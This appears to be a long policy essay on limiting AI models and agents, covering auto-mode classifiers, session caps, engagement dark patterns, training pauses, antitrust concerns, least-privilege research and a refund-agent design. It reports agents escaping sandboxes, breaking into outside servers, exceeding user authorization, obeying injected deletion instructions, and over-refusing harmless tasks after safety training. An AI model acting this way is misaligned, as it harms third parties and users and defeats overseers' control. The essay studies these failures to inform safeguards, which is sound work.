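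People also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions got longer, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A long session can therefore weaken the human check on an agent even if the agent's behavior doesn't change.

The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so the experiment may understate how carefully real users read. But even if real users were three times as careful as the testers, they would catch only about 41 percent, so the bias would have to be very large to close the gap with auto mode.

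The comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. Suppose the system flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would occur in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate, reversing the result. Anthropic did not publish the actual flagging rates. People also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

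In the test with hidden instructions, Anthropic's models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves. The test is therefore good evidence for correcting models but very weak evidence for auto mode's classifier.

Anthropic reports that auto mode's success at catching dangerous commands did not decline over a session. But the commands in that experiment were obviously dangerous, and a classifier could do well on those while missing subtler ones. According to Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense*, Anthropic researchers found in May that models missed subtly dangerous actions up to 30 times more often near the end of a long interaction.

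### Did auto mode loosen a limit or replace a broken one?

For most users, auto mode seems to have replaced a limit that had largely stopped working. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent has more autonomy than its settings indicate if people approve its requests as a formality. By that standard, many Claude Code users were running an almost autonomous agent before August, even though they still clicked to approve its requests.

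Many users had already stopped approving each action by hand. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. As of June, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, so it restores a check that the users who wrote them had removed. But Anthropic did not force users who had already chosen another default to switch, so some of those who most needed the check may have kept it off.

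Auto mode, the new default, is a looser limit for someone who read every prompt carefully. The experiment suggests that such people are rare and that they lose little protection against obvious dangers. Auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers caught. Using both checks would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent, only six more than auto mode alone.

A careful person may still have information the classifier lacks, for example that a folder contains the only copy of a customer's records. Anthropic itself recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

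Auto mode also lets agents work longer without interruption, so they have more opportunities to do harm. The testers missed 910 dangerous commands and auto mode missed 116. If those rates held in real use, an agent in auto mode would have to propose almost eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than got past the testers. Longer sessions alone seem unlikely to increase the number that much.

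A bigger worry is that everyone in auto mode relies on the same classifier, so anything it misses at one company it will probably miss at others. A careless user affects only one project. When Anthropic tested the classifier on Anthropic's own security incidents, the classifier missed nearly all of one model's harmful actions.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Teams and businesses that adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests, which are batches of code changes submitted for review. Auto mode may not have caused the increase, because the busiest teams may have been the most eager to adopt it. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful work.

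The company's wish to remove the prompts is easy to understand. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so even brief waits add up.

All of these figures come from Anthropic or from testers it hired, so independent results would be useful, and other organizations could get them fairly cheaply. *Agent Reliability Profiles* recommends showing reviewers a mix of harmless and seriously wrong proposals, blocking the wrong ones before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers notice. A bank could do this with its own staff and agents, then run the same proposals through the classifier.

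### Running time as a selling point

AI companies advertise how long their models can work alone. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said the model had stayed focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. In August 2026, it promoted auto mode partly as a way to make models like Claude Opus 5 more practical to leave "running for hours on large tasks". One customer it featured, the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight.

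An action budget that stops an agent after an hour looks like a defect if the product's appeal is that it works all night. Customers can easily compare running times but usually can't compare how often agents misbehave, so a company that sets a tight budget loses a visible selling point in exchange for a safety benefit that customers mostly can't see. Microsoft faced similar pressure in 2023, when it began raising Bing's turn cap four days after imposing it.

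Companies also sell higher limits. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) describes a ChatGPT message that counts down the user's remaining replies from a better model and suggests upgrading to a Business plan "to keep the conversation going". Charging people more for using more computing power is reasonable, but paying does not make a long conversation safer, so a cap that disappears when the customer pays is a weak safety measure.

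If a company lists its caps as safeguards for users but loosens them for those who pay, it should be able to explain why paying users need less protection. Better monitoring on business accounts could be a good reason, but in most cases the cap was more likely there to control costs.

### Designs that keep people talking

In a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, Joshi and colleagues reviewed earlier research on "dark patterns", deceptive or manipulative designs that may undermine users' choices or well-being. They identified 37 that could apply to chatbots, several of which work directly against a limit on conversation length.

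ChatGPT and Claude often end an answer with a question or a suggested next step. ChatGPT has also used teasers, which offer to reveal something if the user continues. Replika rewards people for logging in every day of the week. These features can be useful or fun, but they give people a reason to continue when they might otherwise have stopped.

ChatGPT's break reminder has a similar problem. Its "Keep chatting" option is a large black button, while the other option, "This was helpful", is small text that doesn't make clear it is a way to stop. A company that wanted more people to take breaks could make both options equally prominent and label the second one "End chat".

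Some companion apps go further and discourage people from leaving. Joshi and colleagues cite a study in which companion chatbots responded to 37 percent of goodbyes with appeals to guilt or the fear of missing out. These tactics increased conversation after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A time limit would help, because the chatbot can't talk a user out of a cutoff that the software enforces.

The report illustrates the 37 patterns with examples but doesn't establish how common most of them are or how much harm they do. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern can emerge from training without anyone intending it. *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), published by the state of Virginia, finds little scientific evidence so far that particular designs cause emotional harm across the population, but it considers designs that maximize engagement a legitimate policy concern.

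Developers can make conversations easier to leave without settling that question first. Joshi and colleagues recommend natural breaks, summaries of how much time people have spent, and letting conversations end by default. A chatbot that stops after answering a user's question would shorten many conversations without a turn cap.

A company that restricts its chatbot risks losing users who liked the old design. Straight Arrow cites reporting that users were leaving Character.AI after safety changes made its chatbots less compelling. It also describes a growing number of small chatbot services with fewer safeguards, often built on open-weight models. Some of the people most affected by a restriction may therefore end up using a less safe product. This reduces the benefit of one company's restriction but doesn't eliminate it, because many people won't bother to switch.

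### When companies accepted the cost

Commercial pressure doesn't always win. After the break-ins of July 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down work that they considered important.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using some higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed off until someone had reviewed them or Anthropic had better monitoring. Product teams also stopped developing new features while their engineers worked on security, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

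OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. In late September, it paused training of its latest models again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. The first round of improvements had not been enough. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped a secure sandbox again the weekend before.

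Losing a few weeks of training could delay a model by about as long, and in a close race a rival could release a better one in the meantime. Neither company published an estimate of what it lost by pausing, so it is hard to say how large a sacrifice the pauses were. The companies kept selling their existing models.

A short pause may also have been good business. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) observes that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable rival. Both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have driven away customers and investors and damaged goodwill in Washington.

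Both companies paused their models after the models had harmed outsiders, so the pauses don't show that a company will restrict its models when the danger is less visible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Why a company may hesitate to act alone

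A simple calculation shows when competition makes the difference. Suppose a restriction saves a company $b$ by preventing incidents and costs it $c$ in delayed or lost work. If its rivals don't adopt the same restriction, it also loses $d$ in business to them. The company gains from acting alone only if

$$b > c + d.$$

If every competitor adopts the restriction, customers can't switch to a less restricted model, so $d$ falls to zero and each company gains whenever $b > c$. For example, if $b$ is \$50 million, $c$ is \$20 million and $d$ is \$40 million, each company gains \$30 million if they all act, but a company that acts alone loses \$10 million, so none has a financial reason to go first.

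This also helps explain why the pauses came when they did. A public break-in makes the next incident look more likely and more damaging, which raises $b$, possibly enough to justify acting alone. But $b$ includes only the company's own losses. When OpenAI's models took over servers at Hugging Face, much of the damage fell on Hugging Face. A company that counts only its own losses will restrict its models too little even without competitors.

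Employees of AI companies describe the problem in similar terms. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who know what their companies fear losing. Those companies do, however, have an interest in blaming competition for decisions they could make differently.

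An agreement would also need a way to check that everyone kept to it. A company could promise to limit its internal agents but quietly give them more access, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish several measures, including how well they oversee their agents' actions. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these figures. If its rivals did the same, each company could see whether the others were loosening their limits.

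### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, which protects customers from agreements not to compete. In the calculation above, the agreement works by removing $d$, the business a company loses when customers prefer a less restricted product. This removes an incentive that safety researchers consider harmful, but it also takes away customers' option to choose the less restricted product.

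On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the four want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

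Most of the alleged coordination took place in public. On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging companies to cooperate on slowing down. The leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also point to a July statement, apparently the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs object to competitors slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They describe a joint slowdown as replacing individual accountability with collective restraint. Their position has some appeal, because a group of powerful companies could use safety as an excuse to spend less on improving their products. But it leaves each company at a disadvantage if it slows down alone, which is the main reason it might not do so.

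The case is about the pace of development, not turn caps or sandboxes, and the complaint doesn't establish that the companies broke the law. Still, the same argument could apply to some limits on how models run. If every chatbot company agreed to end conversations after 30 minutes, subscribers would get less for their money and couldn't avoid the limit by switching companies. An agreement to tell each other about newly discovered sandbox flaws would be much easier to defend, since it wouldn't make anyone's product worse.

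The companies disagree about how much legal protection they need. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies do not have to wait for an exemption or a new law. The lawsuit came six days later. Even if it fails, it may make company lawyers more nervous about joint commitments. Anthropic evidently knew of the legal risk before the suit, since in August it had called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective" way to coordinate.

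The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A law can apply the same limit to every competitor without any agreement between them. But President Donald Trump has rejected calls for new federal rules and told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China. States can still act within their own borders. California's time limits for minors take effect in July 2027, and competing companion chatbot companies there will all have to impose them.

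## When is restricting a model sound safety practice?

California's power to impose the same time limit on every companion chatbot company doesn't make the limit a good one. The strongest case for restricting models concerns agents and comes from Li and Zhao's *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026). They argue that least privilege, enforced outside the model, is the solution itself rather than a stopgap until training improves.

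### The argument that least privilege is the fix

Suppose an agent proposes the command to delete user 7731. Nothing in the command is harmful to read. Whether running it does harm depends on whether the agent's user authorized the deletion. If $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority that an action $a$ exercises, and $A$ is the authority the user granted, the agent has overstepped when

$$\text{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A.$$

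Li and Zhao build their argument on this difference between words and actions:

1. When a chatbot writes something harmful, the harm is in the text, so a model can learn to recognize such text and withhold it.
2. When an agent acts, the harm lies in exceeding the user's grant, or in obeying an instruction from someone who had no right to give it.
3. The model can't see the grant, or tell where an instruction really came from, because neither is in the text it reads.
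4. Training can therefore teach the model only the surface signs of danger. Something that holds the grant has to check each action before it runs.

Their evidence comes from three of their own studies. One tested models that developers had trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Given a hidden instruction to delete an account as part of "QA testing", the original model refused, but the specially trained one complied in 78 percent of such attacks. The same kind of training made agents fail at the first step of 47 to 77 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 3 percent for the original model. These results are good evidence that some safety training makes agents worse.

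*FORTIS*, a benchmark by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), bears most directly on authority. Ten leading models handled requests about email, online shopping and files. Each model first chose a "skill", a set of written instructions for a type of task, and then chose tools to carry out an assigned skill. Broader options were always available and usually needed less input. Li and Zhao report that models kept to least privilege at both stages for under 15 percent of requests.

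That figure makes the models look more prone to choosing too much power than they were, because it also counts choosing too little as a failure. It multiplies the rate at which a model chose exactly the right skill by the rate at which it chose exactly the right tools. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best model, that is 54.8 percent times 26.1 percent, or 14.3 percent. But Opus chose too much power, or gave no usable answer, in only 35.5 percent of skill choices and 47.4 percent of tool choices. By the same multiplication, it avoided those errors at both stages about 34 percent of the time, which is still poor. Li and Zhao also write that models abstained in under 1.5 percent of cases, but the benchmark's results show GPT-5.4 giving no usable answer in 22.8 percent of tool choices.

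The claim that a model can't see the grant is the weakest part of the argument. *FORTIS* hid the privilege levels from the models and didn't ask them to prefer the narrower option. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of telling them in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* Each of their 544 scenarios offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could do the job, but each ordinary tool failed the first time the agent used it. With neither labels nor instructions about privilege, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in 38.4 percent of scenarios. Labels showing each tool's privilege cut this to 19.1 percent, and adding an instruction to use the least privilege cut it to 2.9 percent. Irrelevant labels in the same format didn't help.

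Even with both the labels and the instruction, Qwen used a powerful tool at some point in 39.3 percent of scenarios, often after trying the ordinary tools. The powerful tools were never necessary, because an ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt.

Training can help too, if it targets the right behavior. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), who built those 544 scenarios, found in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* that training a model to refuse harmful requests barely reduced its use of overly powerful tools in one case and increased it in another. This supports Li and Zhao. Yang and colleagues then trained models to prefer the narrower tool and to retry after an error. On scenarios it had not trained on, Qwen3-8B's rate of using overly powerful tools fell from 64.9 to 27.0 percent.

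In both of these studies, the agent had permission to use every tool, so they measure restraint more than whether an agent stays within the permission it was given. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, using 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's code there. The software allowed such actions, so only the model's judgment could prevent them. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs, with rates ranging from 10.5 to 26.6 percent depending on the model and setup. Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference overall.

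Models can evidently infer much of a grant from ordinary instructions, since they stayed within it about four times out of five. Li and Zhao's claim that safe action "cannot be installed in weights" is therefore too strong, but no training method so far comes close to the reliability needed for an agent that can delete accounts or move money.

The outside check also depends on someone specifying what the agent is authorized to do. If a user never says whether the agent may post on a forum, someone has to write a rule for the checking software, and they can then give the same rule to the model. The check's advantage is that it applies the rule every time, regardless of the model's reasoning. Li and Zhao acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to specify authority for open-ended tasks.

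### Harm with permitted access

An agent can also do harm without exceeding its permissions. *AC4A* (2026), which describes an access-control system for agents, calls such control "necessary but insufficient", because it can keep an agent within its permissions but can't ensure that the agent acts correctly. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a confidential document and to send messages outside the company, and so can leak the document by doing both.

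More precise permissions solve part of this problem. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, agree with Li and Zhao that authorization matters more than the model's alignment, but they point out that permission to send mail doesn't determine which mail the agent may send. Instead of granting access to tools, they propose specifying what the agent may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change, and how much it may spend. The software would also track where information came from, so that a summary of a confidential document stayed confidential. It would count spending across all the agents working on a task, because two agents that are each allowed one purchase could otherwise make two between them.

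In principle, this would stop the leak in *Bounded Agents*. Wei and Xiong have specified their system but not yet measured it in use, and they concede that even one service outside it leaves a gap in protection. The system also depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool does, which outside companies may not provide.

An agent that is allowed to cancel appointments can still cancel the wrong one, so a list of permitted effects can't settle whether a permitted action was right. Li and Zhao define a safe action as one where the agent does what the user wanted, stays within its authority, and doesn't obey an attacker. Least privilege keeps the agent within its authority and helps protect against attackers, but doing what the user wanted still depends on the model. That is a good reason to reject their suggestion that outside checks let developers remove the model's own defenses. Developers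 should remove the defenses that make models worse, but keep training models to act well with the access they have.

### Who should enforce least privilege

Governments and companies already agree on the basic principle of least privilege. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists it first among its ten principles for managing agents. In its version, an agent's access changes as its task changes. For example, an agent should lose access to a customer's address once its task no longer requires it. Any increase in access needs explicit authorization.

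The Consensus divides the work among several parties. The agent's developer ties permissions to tasks and builds checks that run before each tool call. The deployer, the organization that puts the agent to use, adapts those permissions to its situation and decides which actions need fresh approval. The cloud platform provides isolated environments, and whoever controls the product is responsible for enforcing that isolation.

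This division is sensible because a developer can't know which of a customer's folders are irreplaceable, and most customers can't build a sandbox. It works less well for open-source agents such as OpenClaw. A person who installs one at home becomes the deployer, often without knowing there is such a role. The agent may run with all of that person's permissions, and nobody else can reduce them, so safe defaults matter most for these users. The principle is also still guidance, not an enforceable rule.

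### Limits inside the model

Some researchers want to apply least privilege to the model's own abilities. *No More, No Less* describes how this could work. A language model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, called weight matrices. The researchers rewrite a matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces in a fixed order, and let the model use only the first $g$ of them for a given request:

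$$W(g)=\sum_{i=1}^{g} b_i a_i^{\top}.$$

Here $b_i$ and $a_i$ are the lists of numbers that make up piece $i$. A low $g$ lets the model perform fewer computations, and the highest $g$ restores its full ability. Simply discarding pieces would damage the model unpredictably, so the researchers first train it to work at many values of $g$.

In tests on Pythia-1B, a small model, lower settings hurt performance much more on hard problems than on easy ones. An operator could therefore start with a low setting and raise it only when a problem seemed to need it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, an even smaller model, the researchers reduced performance in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, without a noticeable loss in other subjects.

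This method falls between restriction and correction. It is a restriction because raising the setting restores the model's chemistry ability. But it also resembles correction, since the developer has to retrain the model to make the limit work, and a low setting makes the model less able to compute a dangerous answer.

The researchers warn that clever prompts or further training might recover the suppressed abilities, and nobody has shown that the method works on a leading model. The method is also better suited to suppressing dangerous knowledge than to fixing bad judgment. A shop assistant doesn't need to know chemistry, but an agent needs much the same skills to cancel the right appointment as the wrong one.

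### Operational design domains in automated driving

The car industry has long dealt with a similar problem by defining an operational design domain, meaning the conditions an automated driving system is designed for. Under the standard definition, quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), these can include the environment, area, time of day, and kinds of road and traffic. A system might be designed only for divided highways in dry weather, below a certain speed.

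The best-known dispute over such conditions began in 2016, when Joshua Brown died in Florida after his Tesla hit a truck that had turned in front of it. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the truck driver's turn and Brown's overreliance on the technology. It also found that Autopilot's design had played a major role, and recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, according to CFJC Today's *Investigators cite Tesla Autopilot limits in fatal crash* (2017).

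Tesla said it would evaluate the NTSB's recommendations, which included a limit on where the software would run, Fortune (2017) reported. It also promised to remain "extremely clear" with customers that Autopilot wasn't fully self-driving and that drivers had to stay attentive. That promise concerned what Tesla tells drivers and did not address the limit the NTSB had asked for.

In 2020, after another fatal Tesla crash, the NTSB called for an evaluation of Autopilot that included its ability to operate outside its intended conditions, according to CollisionWeek (2020). The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later found that Autopilot combined "weak usage controls" with a high degree of control over the car. Some cars had left the road while Autopilot was in use on slippery surfaces, against Tesla's recommendations. In December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering every model equipped with Autopilot.

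Waymo's driverless taxis accept trips only within a service area the company has approved. According to a US Senate Commerce Committee document, a highly automated system may be limited to one area but is fully responsible for driving there. This is a demanding standard, because the company can't blame an inattentive driver. Limiting the area makes testing more manageable, since the company can study one city's roads thoroughly before it adds another.

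*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes defining such domains for general AI systems too, including who will use them. According to the paper, most AI audits examine a system's general properties without considering where it will operate. Defining the domain is a useful corrective to testing a model alone.

The comparison with cars fails in an important way because a car doesn't look for ways around its map, whereas OpenAI's models looked for a way out of their sandbox and found one. A sandbox can also become less secure as models improve, but better driving software doesn't make a service area harder to enforce. Conditions are easier to measure for cars too, since a car can check its location and speed, while an agent has no instrument for checking whether a customer's request is routine.

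Tesla's experience applies to agents that never try to escape, because drivers used the system outside its intended conditions and the software allowed it. Users who turn off an agent's permission checks do much the same.

### What makes a limit sound

A simple estimate shows what a good limit has to do. Let $B$ be the most that an agent can cost its operator while it stays within the limit, over a month for example. Let $q$ be the chance that it gets past the limit during that month, $r$ the loss per day once it has, and $T$ the number of days until someone stops it. The expected loss is then at most

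$$B + q\,r\,T.$$

Each part of this estimate suggests a condition. Enforcing the limit outside the model keeps $q$ low, bounding the harm possible within the limit keeps $B$ low, and detecting breaches keeps $T$ low. Testing under the conditions the limit allows shows how much of $B$ the operator is likely to lose. Wider limits raise $B$ and more capable models can raise $q$, so the operator needs a stated criterion for widening the limit and a plan for the behavior that prompted it.

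Replit's code freeze did not meet the condition of outside enforcement, because it was only an instruction that the model could ignore. Separating the live database did meet it. Tesla's advice about slippery roads did not, because drivers could ignore it.

Restrictions on a model need to limit the harm it can do while staying within them. Summer Yue's email agent, for example, had permission to delete anything in her inbox, so it could do serious damage without escaping its restrictions.

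Bing Chat's five-turn cap was sound with respect to testing, at least at first, because it brought public use closer to the shorter conversations Microsoft had tried before launch. The later increases, up to 30 turns, are harder to judge because Microsoft didn't publish tests at each new length.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to detect failures. OpenAI took at least 11 days to notice its agents' July escape, and Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August. A sandbox failure that may do little harm in a few minutes gives a capable agent time to do a great deal if it lasts for months.

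Anthropic's October internet cutoff came with a plan for the models' training but apparently no measurable criterion for ending the cutoff. Such a criterion should also cover changes to the agent. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes letting agents earn more authority, up to a fixed ceiling that the user sets. A new model might have to qualify again even if its access stays the same, because the earlier record belongs to a different model.

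A permanent limit is fine if the operator never intends to give an agent more access and accepts the harm it might do. Such a limit doesn't need a criterion for widening it. The operator should say that the limit is permanent, since a company that calls a limit temporary is promising to work on correcting the agent's behavior.

### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer about 50 refund requests a day, with an average refund of $30. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and decides whether to pay.

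The shop should put its rules in the payment software as well as in the agent's instructions, so that a customer who persuades the agent to send $500 to a new account still doesn't get the money. Before issuing a refund, the software checks that the order belongs to the customer who wrote in, that the refund is no more than the customer paid, and that the money goes back to the original card. A person reviews any refund over $100.

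The $100 limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. If the shop has 10,000 recent orders, a manipulated agent could refund all of them, for up to $1 million. The software therefore needs a daily limit too, say $2,500, which leaves room above the usual $1,500. If the shop runs four copies of the agent, they have to share that limit, because separate limits would allow $10,000 a day. The software should also detect repeated requests, so that the agent doesn't pay twice when the payment system is slow to confirm.

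Besides losing the shop money, the agent could send one customer's address to another, so it should see only the current customer's orders and write only to that customer. It could also wrongly refuse refunds. A spending limit doesn't prevent this, because the agent can refuse every request without exceeding its authority. The shop can let customers appeal to a person and have someone review a sample of refusals each week.

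The shop could test the agent by replaying 3,000 past requests without moving any money. Even if the agent approves no refund it should have refused, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1 percent. At 50 requests a day, that would be one wrong refund every 20 days, costing at most $100. But this estimate holds only for requests like those in the test. If all 3,000 were in English and none involved gift cards, the software should send requests that are in Spanish or involve gift cards to a person.

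The test should also include tools that fail. Qwen3-8B used an unnecessarily powerful tool in 8.1 percent of Parkinson and colleagues' scenarios when every tool worked, but in 70.4 percent when ordinary tools failed on the first attempt. A refund agent that behaves well on a normal day might behave differently when the payment system is down.

To detect breaches, a separate program can compare the bank's records with the approved refunds every night. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each month that a flaw lets the agent exceed the daily limit, and that the shop would then lose $20,000 a day. If the shop notices only when it does its accounts, 15 days later on average, the expected loss is $3,000 a month. With a nightly comparison, it is about $200. The program should also report refunds that the software blocked, because a sudden increase may mean that someone has found a way to manipulate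 the agent.

The shop might later want to raise the limit per refund from $100 to $200. Good results on small orders don't show how the agent handles larger ones, which may attract more fraud. So for orders between $100 and $200, the agent could recommend a decision while a person makes the real one. The person should decide before seeing the recommendation, to avoid approving it by reflex. If the agent recommends no wrong refunds in 300 such cases, its true error rate is probably below 1 percent, and the shop could raise the limit. The shop should write down that criterion before the trial starts. If it switches to a new model, it should go back to $100 until the new model passes the same tests.

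Finally, suppose the shop discovers that its agent gives in too easily to angry customers. The limits keep the cost down but don't make the agent firmer. The shop probably can't retrain the model, but it can improve the instructions, report the problem to the developer or try another model. After each change, it can replay the same angry messages in a simulation without the spending limits and count how often the agent gives in. If that number doesn't fall, the shop can reasonably keep using the agent for small refunds, but it shouldn't raise the limit.
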